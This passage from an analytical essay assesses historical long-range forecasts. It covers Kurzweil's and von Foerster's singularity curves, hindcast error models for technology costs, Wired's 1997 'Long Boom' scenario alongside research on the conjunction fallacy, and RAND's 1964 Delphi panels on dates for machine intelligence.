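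They found much less support for his particular curve, the double exponential. It came third of the four they compared, behind a hyperbola and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, though the scores were too close for a firm ranking. The economist William Nordhaus had found a major break around the Second World War. If the growth rate changed then and has been constant since, as the pair of exponentials implies, there is no continuing acceleration to extrapolate. The four curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards. Nagy and colleagues also calculated when the hyperbolas would become infinite, and found the uncertainty far too large for the dates to be meaningful.

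Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end no later than 2019. He argued that overall growth would continue because a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens. This had already happened at least four times, in the moves from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

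Four successful replacements are evidence for a fifth, but they do not show that it will arrive on time. A replacement has to be cheap and ready for mass production when progress in the old technology levels off, and a ten-year gap would delay every later date by ten years. Other industries have had such gaps. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points to aviation, which progressed far less in the half-century after the first Moon landing and the introduction of the Boeing 747 than in the half-century before. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled lists of historical milestones of the kind Kurzweil used, fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. He preferred the S-curve, on which the pace of change had already peaked.

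Kurzweil also ignored limits that chip engineers knew about. He assumed that halving the distance electrons travel makes a circuit run twice as fast, so that doubling the number of transistors quadruples computing power. By 2001 engineers expected this speed gain to disappear soon. Smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, which let designers run them faster without overheating, but this was about to end. Delays in the wires between transistors were also becoming more important than delays in the transistors. Chip makers had been racing to beat the industry's published schedule, which made growth look faster than exponential for a few years. A forecaster who knew why the curve was steep would have had reason to expect it to become less steep, although the data points alone suggested the opposite.

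*Appendix L*, a historian's online supplement on Kurzweil, objects that his reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. It starts from his claim that progress equal to the whole twentieth century's would take 14 years, and the same amount again only seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and unlimited progress would have to happen within that time. The objection is fair for hyperbolic growth but not for Kurzweil's double exponential growth, whose rates, as he wrote, "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Other writers did accept hyperbolic growth and based their dates on it.

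### The population doomsday of 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists usually assume that animals compete for food and space, so growth slows as a population gets larger. The three argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population can defend itself better against nature and invent more, so its growth rate should rise with its size.

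In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the population *N*. The yearly increase is then *N*²/*C*, where *C* is a constant, and the solution is

*N* = *C* / (*t*c − *t*)

where *t* is the present date and *t*c is the date of the singularity. The population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. A hundred years before the singularity the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, and the one after that 12 and a half.

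Von Foerster and his colleagues let the data determine how strongly growth depends on population, which adds an exponent to the formula. From about two dozen historical estimates they got

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that leaving it out changes the result for 2020 by only 2 per cent. The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The precision was a joke, since the standard error on the date was five and a half years. The table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with approximate real populations.

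| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.3 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The figure of 300 million for the year 1 comes from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. Von Foerster and his colleagues reported a typical deviation of only 7 per cent from the estimates they used, so their good fit at the early end depends on which estimates they collected. The date was also less certain than they thought. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the model, finds that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

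The forecast nevertheless looked accurate for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the table shows that it was. But according to Roodman, the growth rate had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, eight years after the original article, and later fell by half. The real population did not drop below the curve until the mid-1990s, so for about 25 years the formula gave roughly the right number of people although the process it described had stopped. By the start of 2020 it required growth of 14 per cent a year. The predicted doomsday passed in November 2026, when a little over eight billion people were alive.

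Von Foerster and his colleagues would have forecast the 2020 population more accurately if they had assumed a constant growth rate. Their formula gave a rate of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960. Continuing at that rate would have given 6.8 billion people in 2020, about 13 per cent too few, while their hyperbola gave more than three times the actual number.

### Later singularities and what they mean

The search for singularities continued after the failure, partly because the economy had accelerated even more strongly than the population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) explains the economy's stronger acceleration with one extra assumption, that the surplus each person produces is proportional to the number of people. Total surplus is then proportional to the square of the population. If the population follows a hyperbola, output follows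 the square of that hyperbola, which fits estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. The fitted period ends just as population growth was starting to slow.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied a similar formula to history as a whole. He took a list of major events from Kurzweil's 2005 book, which runs from the formation of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and calculated how often such events occurred. In lecture slides, Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives the best fit as

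events per year = 2.054 / (years left until 2029)^1.003

A century before 2029, the formula gives one major event about every 50 years. It fits the list of events almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9989 out of a possible 1. But for an event a billion years ago, the fit is practically the same whether the singularity is in 2029 or 2129. Only the last few events on the list can distinguish those dates, and recent history gives the compiler the most candidates to choose from. The 2029 date matches Kurzweil's date for human-level machine intelligence but does not independently confirm it, because Korotayev used Kurzweil's list.

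Korotayev's formula does not forecast machine intelligence either. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article in the same tradition, treats the singularity as an inflection point after which the trend will not continue, just as the trend in population growth did not. On this reading, the formula would imply that change slows after about 2029, nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil expected. Johansen and Sornette likewise interpret their date, 2052 give or take ten years, as a change to a different kind of behaviour.

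Roodman made the most careful of these fits, using estimates of gross world product (the total value of what the world produces) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Earlier authors had fitted a smooth line and treated the effects of plagues and wars only as errors in the data. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process itself, so that one bad century could delay later growth. Starting from 2019, his model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

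He also explained that the acceleration depends on improving technology. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, each unit of input produces twice as much, so output quadruples. People can then invest four times as much in the next round, so each input triples and output grows ninefold.

Roodman did not conclude that output would become infinite, since the time new ideas take to spread is enough to prevent that. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He took the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or down, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median year of 2047. He presents this as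 an outside view, based only on the historical pattern, to set against the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

World output grew more slowly after 1990 than Roodman's model predicted. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7 per cent a year. The simple curve Roodman drew through the data, with its singularity in 2047, requires annual growth of 6.4 per cent by 2019 and 8.5 per cent by 2026. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. He attributes the shift to steady growth to the demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they get richer. Before it, more output meant more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. The transition broke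 that loop, which is also why von Foerster's forecast failed.

Machines that could replace human workers might restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of them. That makes an economic explosion conceivable, but nobody can use the curve to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. The curve can return to its old path only if something like machine intelligence arrives, and the historical data don't indicate when that will happen.

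### Tests of ordinary extrapolation

The record of exponential extrapolation is much better documented, because researchers have tested it on many technologies at once. They use hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. They compared six formulas, including a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The most elaborate formula, which combined the two, matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.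 Korotayev's near-perfect fit may therefore also be a poor guide to how well his curve forecasts.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law is only slightly better than Moore's law, and that the two usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. This is because production has tended to grow exponentially, so time and total output rise together. If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more and more slowly under Wright's law.

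Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount *μ*, plus a random shock whose typical size is *K*. The shocks never fade, so a bad year leaves costs higher in every later year. The forecaster has to estimate *μ* from *m* past yearly changes and then projects it *τ* years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

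*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the data record. If a forecaster uses ten years of data to look 30 years ahead, error in the estimated slope adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it allows, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A correction for these runs, with a strength *θ* of 0.63, brought the model into line. The squared error becomes *K*² × *A*/(1 + *θ*²), where

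*A* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2*θ*(*m* − 1)/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Dividing the square root of the squared error in cost by the yearly rate of improvement converts it to an error in years. For transistors, *μ* is −0.50 and *K* is 0.24, based on 37 yearly changes. At a horizon of 20 years, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is 1.81, a factor of about six. Dividing 1.81 by 0.50 gives an error of 3.6 years. The table shows the same calculation for computer memory and hard disks, with the result applied to a forecast made in 2000 for 2020.

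| Technology | Time for cost to halve | Typical cost error after 20 years | Typical date error | 95% range around 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 17 months | 6-fold | 3.6 years | 2013–2027 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 18 months | 18-fold | 6.4 years | 2007–2033 |
| Hard disks | 14 months | 16-fold | 4.8 years | 2010–2030 |

A sixfold error in the cost of a transistor is small compared with the 22,000-fold fall over 20 years at this pace. Fast improvement makes dates easier to forecast than prices, because the trend soon makes up for a period of slow progress. For transistors, the typical date error is about 1.5 years when forecasting five years ahead and 2.3 years when forecasting ten years ahead. Bostrom's view that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years therefore looks slightly too pessimistic.

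There are reasons to make the ranges somewhat wider. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the start of a trend cannot yet tell which technologies to leave out. At horizons beyond about 11 years, they also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, so a date that far ahead is more likely to be too early than too late. The parameters are for components, but a computer's price-performance also depends on its design and on how well programs use it.

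A forecast of hardware parity must also allow for uncertainty about the brain's computing power. A tenfold error in that estimate shifts the date by 4.6 years at the transistor's rate of improvement. Combined with the typical trend error of 3.6 years, this gives an error of about six years either way. A forecaster in 2000 who expected parity in 2020 should therefore have allowed for twice that error, or any year from about 2008 to 2032. Kurzweil's and Moravec's hardware dates are reasonable if read with that margin.

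The record therefore supports trusting an exponential forecast of falling hardware costs for about 20 years ahead, as long as engineers know of no obstacle that will stop the fall sooner. Kurzweil's double exponential gives nearly the same dates over that period, so his forecasts for the 2040s depend on it, but not those for the 2020s. Every technology eventually levels off, as an S-curve predicts, but forecasters cannot find the ceiling from early data and have to get it from physics or engineering. Hyperbolas fit some long stretches of the past well, but the record gives no reason to trust their dates at any horizon. The only date that has passed was wrong, and most of the people who calculated the others do not expect growth to become infinite.

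## Written scenarios of 2020

In "The Long Boom" (*Wired*, July 1997), Schwartz and Leyden tell the history of 1980 to 2020 as a historian might write it afterwards, without fitting a curve. Most of the article is in the present tense, so past and imagined events read alike. The mailing list Nettime preserves the main text, and Kottke reprints the sidebar in *Revisiting the Long Boom*.

### How the story fits together

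New technology and political openness drive the events in the story. The technology comes in five waves. The first begins with personal computers around 1980, and the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly soon starts another in telecommunications. Biotechnology and alternative energy follow around 2000, and nanotechnology, which here means building things atom by atom, arrives in 2015.

In the scenario, technology brings prosperity by raising productivity. By the 1990s companies had spent billions on computers with little effect on official productivity figures. Schwartz and Leyden, citing the economist Paul Romer, explained that people take about a generation to learn to use a new technology well, and they expected the gains to show up around 2000. Free trade and deregulation then spread the growth to Asia, Europe, Russia and Latin America. Prosperity pays for better schools, reduces crime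 and makes people more generous, and in 2020 nearly every country helps to send four astronauts to Mars.

The most intelligent things computers do in the story are reading handwriting and translating speech. Schwartz and Leyden ask only briefly, near the end, what will happen if people one day confront "a new species of their own making".

Schwartz and Leyden took the year 2020 from an analogy between the 40 years after 1980 and the 40 years after 1940, when wartime inventions and new trading institutions had led to the post-war boom. In this analogy, the 1990s correspond to the 1950s and the 2000s to the 1960s. But they did not apply the analogy to the end of the boom. By their own dates, the earlier boom ended in 1973, which would put the end of the new one in 2013.

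The sidebar lists ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short:

- a new cold war between China and the United States
- technology that fails to raise productivity
- a Russia that mafias run or that turns to threatening nationalism
- a halt to European integration
- a climate crisis that disrupts the food supply
- a major rise in crime and terrorism
- a surge in cancer from pollution
- soaring energy prices
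- a plague that kills upward of 200 million people
- a cultural backlash against progress

### The dated claims and what happened

| Claim in the scenario | Its date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online sales reach $10 billion | 2000 | US shops alone sold more than $25 billion online that year |
| Scientists finish mapping the human genome | 2001 | Draft in 2001, finished version in 2003 |
| Teledesic's satellites provide internet everywhere | 2002 | The company stopped work that year without a network |
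| Videophones catch on | About 2005 | Roughly right |
| World economy grows 6 per cent a year | 2005 onwards | About 3.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019 |
| Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors | About 2010 | 2005 |
| Doctors perfect a gene therapy for cancer | About 2012 | First US approval of a gene-modified cell treatment in 2017, for one kind of leukaemia |
| Reliable simultaneous translation | 2015 | Early versions that made many errors |
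| Engineers build objects atom by atom | 2015 | No such industry by 2020 |
| Quantum computing takes over from microprocessors | From about 2015 | Computers still ran on microprocessors in 2020 |
| Tiny machines repair cells in the body | 2018 | None by 2020 |
| Almost all new cars are hybrids, mostly using hydrogen | 2020 | Hydrogen powered fewer than one new car in a thousand |
| People land on Mars | 2020 | Nobody had gone by late 2026 |

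The technical claims up to 2010 did well, except the one about satellites, and those about online sales and Intel's chip were too cautious. Nearly all the claims for later years failed, partly because the horizon was longer and partly because more of them depended on new inventions. In 1997 chips and online shopping were already on steady trends, and the genome project had money and a timetable, but nobody had made the inventions needed for atom-by-atom construction, useful quantum computers or a general cure for cancer. Schwartz and Leyden nevertheless thought that the basic science for all five waves was in place.

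Quantum computing also serves the plot. Chip makers reach a limit around 2010, and quantum computing "clicks in" just as progress begins to slow. A reader accepts this convenient timing because the story needs it, but as a forecast it requires two uncertain events to happen within a few years of each other. Kurzweil's claim that a new technology would always be ready when the old one levelled off depends on similar timing.

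The growth claim is the most important because the rest of society's improvement depends on it. Schwartz and Leyden wrote that the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and in their scenario growth rose to 6 per cent by 2005 and stayed there. On that path output would have nearly tripled between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Growth was faster than the old rate, but the rate rose only about a quarter as much as in the scenario. The claim in their 1999 book, written with Joel Hyatt, was easier to meet. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom* quotes it as a range of 4 to 6 per cent, and actual growth fell just short of that.

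In the story, 11 billion people watch the Mars landing, which contradicts its claim that birth rates have fallen and the population has largely stabilised. To reach 11 billion from 5.9 billion in 1997, the population would have had to grow by 2.7 per cent a year, faster than the peak rate, reached in 1968. The contradiction is easy to miss in a narrative, though anyone working with a formula would have noticed it at once.

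The political claims were the least accurate. Russia was supposed to have a solid economy and calm relations with the West from about 2005, and hydrogen cars were supposed to make the oil market collapse by 2008. Dunn points out that oil instead reached its highest price ever that year. But some social claims were right. The US government ran a budget surplus in 2000, and the number of Americans on welfare had fallen by more than half by about 2002.

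### Whether it was a prediction

Schwartz and Leyden wrote near the beginning that their story was "not a prediction, but a scenario", and repeated the point near the end. They wanted it to be plausible, because the technology and the rise of Asia were already under way, and positive, because they believed that people without a hopeful picture of the future become short-sighted and mean. The people who sold and reviewed the book were less careful about this distinction. The publisher, Hachette Book Group, describes what "we can expect" by 2020 on its page for *The Long Boom*. Knowledge at Wharton calls it "not a book of predictions", but writes in its opening paragraph that the authors "predict" twenty years of growth.

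Scenario planners separate predetermined factors, which they expect in any future, from critical uncertainties, which could go either way. Schwartz and Leyden's article contains both. They treated the rise of Asia as predetermined, writing that it "simply can't be stopped", and thought much of the technology would "almost inevitably" appear by 2020. Readers can fairly judge these statements as predictions, even if the article as a whole is called a scenario. Schwartz and Leyden predicted China's rise well but nanotechnology badly.

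Leyden later decided that the story had largely come true, according to Reinvent's *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, a page on his own site. In an essay written 25 years after the article, he pointed out that internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion, that China had lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty, and that the Dow Jones share index had risen from 5,000 to 30,000. He admitted he had been wrong about Mars and about progress on climate change. He also wrote that all ten spoilers had appeared in some form without stopping the boom. Schwartz has not changed his mind either. In Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022), he expects progress to continue despite more wars, panics and pandemics.

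In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf quotes Leyden's essay and objects to it. He assigns the article every semester in a course on the history of the digital future. He starts from the writer Dan Davies's rule that people who make no predictions never know what to be surprised by, and adds that people who change their predictions afterwards to fit events will "never learn a single damn thing". He considers a scenario of this kind a prediction with "built-in plausible deniability", because its writers take the credit if it comes true and say it was only a scenario if it does not.

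Karpf is right about Leyden's evidence. Leyden chose his measures after the event, and the passage gives no figure for the growth of the world economy, which was the article's central number. Share indices rise over most 25-year periods. A 1999 Publishers Weekly review, *The Long Boom*, likened the book's optimism to that of *Dow 36,000*, which predicted that the index would reach that level within a few years. It got there in 2021, far too late for the forecast to count as a success. Karpf is less fair about the spoilers, which he says barely come up in the article. Its closing pages discuss whether Russia, China and Europe will take the hopeful path, and how the First World War ended an earlier age of optimism, but they don't estimate how likely these dangers were.

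Admirers of the sidebar also reinterpret its predictions to fit events. Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) traces how the list spread on Twitter that November and confirms that the list is genuine. Kottke counts seven of the ten spoilers as having come true, including the plague and the halt to European integration. But estimates of deaths from Covid-19 run from about 7 million to about 30 million, far below the 200 million in the sidebar's plague, and the European Union has admitted 13 countries since 1997, although Britain left. Fewer of the spoilers would count as having come true if they were judged as strictly as the Mars landing.

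It would also have been surprising if none of the dangers had happened. If ten independent dangers each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 89 per cent. Schwartz and Leyden could have done this calculation in 1997 to see how fragile their story was. Leyden maintains that all ten can happen without ending the boom, but then it is hard to say what would have counted as ending it.

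Leyden has since written another hopeful scenario, covering 2025 to 2050. Karpf notes that it also has a list of ten spoilers. Socrates (2026) reports in *The Great Progression* that a book version is on the way and that AI is now one of its three main technologies.

### Why detail makes a story more believable and less probable

A scenario comes true as written only if every step in it happens. If there are ten independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is

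0.8^10 = 0.107, or about 11 per cent

Steps in a good story are seldom independent, because earlier ones make later ones easier. A richer world, for example, could more easily afford a trip to Mars. The chance of the whole story is therefore the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given that those before it have happened. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier steps have happened, the story has a chance of 0.8 × 0.95^9, or about 50 per cent. A story can never be more likely than its least likely step. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. If hydrogen cars had really made the oil price collapse in 2008, cheaper petrol would have given drivers less reason to buy them.

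This arithmetic does not refute "The Long Boom" on its own. A full account of what happened between 1997 and 2020 would also have looked very improbable in 1997. Schwartz and Leyden can reasonably ask to be judged on the broad outcome, which the world could have reached by many routes. But the details may make readers more confident of that outcome, even though each added detail can only make the whole story less likely.

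Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how strong this effect is. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable, yet 85 per cent chose it. Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with the shorter option worded to include "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still rated the longer description more likely. They concluded that people judge probability by how well a description fits the picture in their heads.

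A story about the future can seem more likely when it includes a plausible cause. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave an average of 2.2 per cent. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave an average of 3.1 per cent, even though an earthquake there is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

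People trained in forecasting made the same error. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations between the two powers.

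| Event in 1983 | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30 per cent (cause: dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Adding a sentence about how an event might happen changed professional estimates more than threefold. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the longer question usefully reminded forecasters of Poland, which those given the short question had not considered. If so, the short-question group's estimate was more than three times too low. Otherwise, the other group's estimate was too high.

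Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. Picturing individual cases makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. A reader of "The Long Boom" could likewise imagine 100 possible versions of 2020, count those in which the economy boomed, and then count how many of these also included people reaching Mars.

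### What imagining a future does to forecasts

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even without a written story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win then thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of many such experiments, confirms the general effect. It proposes that people who imagine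 a possibility temporarily treat it as true and check how well it fits what they know, and that they keep some of the resulting confidence afterwards.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a task closer to expert scenario writing than students' football predictions, as part of research on expert forecasts that lasted almost twenty years. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes how Tetlock first asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100 per cent, as they should. He then had them work through detailed sub-scenarios involving elections, referendum results and economic downturns, and put a probability on each. These probabilities added up to 158 per cent on average, and to 209 per cent among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw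 on many ideas and usually forecast best.

Forecasters can scale such numbers back until they add up to 100, but the foxes did not return to their original estimates. Their accuracy fell to the level of the "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea. According to Econlib (2006), which covers the same work and a similar exercise on Japan's economy, the experts had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Canada and Japan are only two cases, and the dramatic outcomes did not occur in either, so an exercise that made such outcomes seem likelier was bound to look bad. Still, these experts had considered many futures, whereas someone who reads a single hopeful story has no alternatives to compare it with, so all the extra confidence goes to one outcome.

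Scenario exercises can do better when participants are careful about probability. Tetlock's later forecasting effort, the Good Judgment Project, gave its volunteers less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to examine assumptions, identify driving forces, consider best and worst cases, and make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. In *Better forecasting*, Collins counts the programme as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement.

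### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could still help planners by stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and helping to set limits on its probability. A company that has worked through several futures can look for decisions that would work in all of them and watch for early signs of each, as Vinge recommended in 2005. "The Long Boom" was of little use for this because it developed only one future. A second story in which, say, Russia turned hostile and energy prices soared would have made readers think about what to do if the events in the sidebar happened.

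Writing a scenario out in full also exposes its assumptions. Schwartz and Leyden had to explain how computers would make people better off, so readers can see that they assumed productivity would rise about a generation after personal computers arrived, governments would keep trade open, and the gains would reach most people. A forecast of 6 per cent growth alone would not have shown these assumptions. Karpf could complain that they neglected the distribution of wealth only because they had spelled out how they expected wealth to spread.

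A scenario's coherence is not evidence for its date, because an author can shift every event by ten years without making the story less coherent. "The Long Boom" took its date from a loose parallel with the post-war decades. A measured trend or the record of similar projects could have provided evidence separate from the story. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, supported its dates with separate forecasts.

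## Expert panels and surveys

A single forecaster may rely on an odd view of the brain or a favourite trend curve. Asking many experts should cancel out some of these errors, provided the experts do not all share them. Halal's TechCast panel used this approach to estimate when machine intelligence would arrive. It adapted the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation began developing in the late 1940s.

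### How the Delphi method works

When experts meet face to face, they tend to defer to the most senior or most fluent person, and they dislike abandoning a view they have stated in public. In a Delphi survey, they fill in questionnaires separately. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, without names, and invite them to reconsider their own. *Delphi* (2016), a guide to the method, treats anonymity and feedback as its two essential features.

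The first large Delphi study of technology was by Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 replied, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and the science panel worked through them as follows:

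1. Members listed inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced these to 49 items.
2. For each item, members spread their probability over a series of future periods. The organisers worked out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
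3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and asked for objections. They sent back 17 of the others, some of them reworded, and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
4. Members saw the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and gave their final dates.

Answers could change a lot between rounds. For the widespread use of drugs to change personality, the median was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Across the study, the spread of answers to a repeated question typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording explained some of the narrowing, and they were even less sure why the medians had moved. Some panel members had also dropped out and others had joined. The drug forecast moved by 67 years within a few months, without any great discovery in between, so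 it depended heavily on how the organisers ran the survey.

### What the RAND panels expected

The automation panel's main item on machine intelligence was originally "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The answers were so scattered that the upper quartile was "never". The organisers replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. They later added that "comprehends" meant only responding to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median answer became 1995 and then 1990. People could check whether a machine met the new wording, but a high test score is a much smaller achievement than the original one.

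AI models that can read a printed question with a diagram and give a sensible answer arrived in the 2020s, more than thirty years after the median date of 1990. Panel members typically placed their 90 per cent date 1.8 times as far ahead as their even-chance date. For an event expected in 1990, that would give a 90 per cent date of about 2011, which is still too early.

| Forecast of 1964 | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
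|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Roughly right |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station by late 2026 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Only experimental implants by 2026 |
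| The same link (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | As above |

As with "The Long Boom", the forecasts that did well were about developments already under way. Engineers had launched communications satellites and the contraceptive pill was on sale, while fusion and machine intelligence still needed discoveries.

The automation panel's median date for office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce fell between 1974 and 1979, and almost all members thought the resulting unemployment would be very serious. Instead, the number of employed Americans rose by about a quarter during the 1970s.

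In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, Bauman (2020) credits the panels with foreseeing artificial organs, automated translation and the loss of some jobs to robots. Their dates were often less accurate. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts has translating machines in use by 1984, about thirty years before free online translation became tolerably good. Bauman also points out that the population panel expected eight billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel expected 5.1 billion in 2000, when the actual population was 6.1 billion. Its error was slightly larger than that of von Foerster's doomsday formula, which gave 6.9 billion.

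### Sackman's criticism

Ten years later another RAND researcher attacked the method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 of the several hundred Delphi studies then in existence and compared the usual procedure with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He had four main complaints:

- Organisers had no consistent way of choosing experts, and in many cases laymen gave indistinguishable answers.
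- Vague questions produced results that people could interpret in several ways.
- Panel members made snap judgements on complicated subjects.
- Agreement came from group pressure, because members learned what the majority thought and moved towards it.

Sackman recommended that companies and governments stop using Delphi until somebody had validated it. His most fundamental objection was that nobody had compared the answers with an independent measure of the truth, so the accuracy of the forecasts was "necessarily suspect". But he had not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods, and he said the unreliability of most Delphi results was suggested, not proven.

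Gordon and Helmer had already admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous and that their experts were not equally competent in every subject. They argued that long-range planners have to rely on somebody's judgement, and that the same faults are usually worse in a committee or a casual guess. This is a good reason to prefer Delphi to an ordinary meeting, but not to trust the dates it produces.

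RAND's experiments provide more direct evidence against the idea that feedback only produces conformity. According to Dalkey, in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, answers become more accurate from round to round where researchers can check them. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that disagreement within a group was more closely related to its accuracy on predictions than on questions of fact. However, these experiments used facts from reference books and events in the near future, and researchers can't test a thirty-year forecast in the same way until the thirty years have passed.

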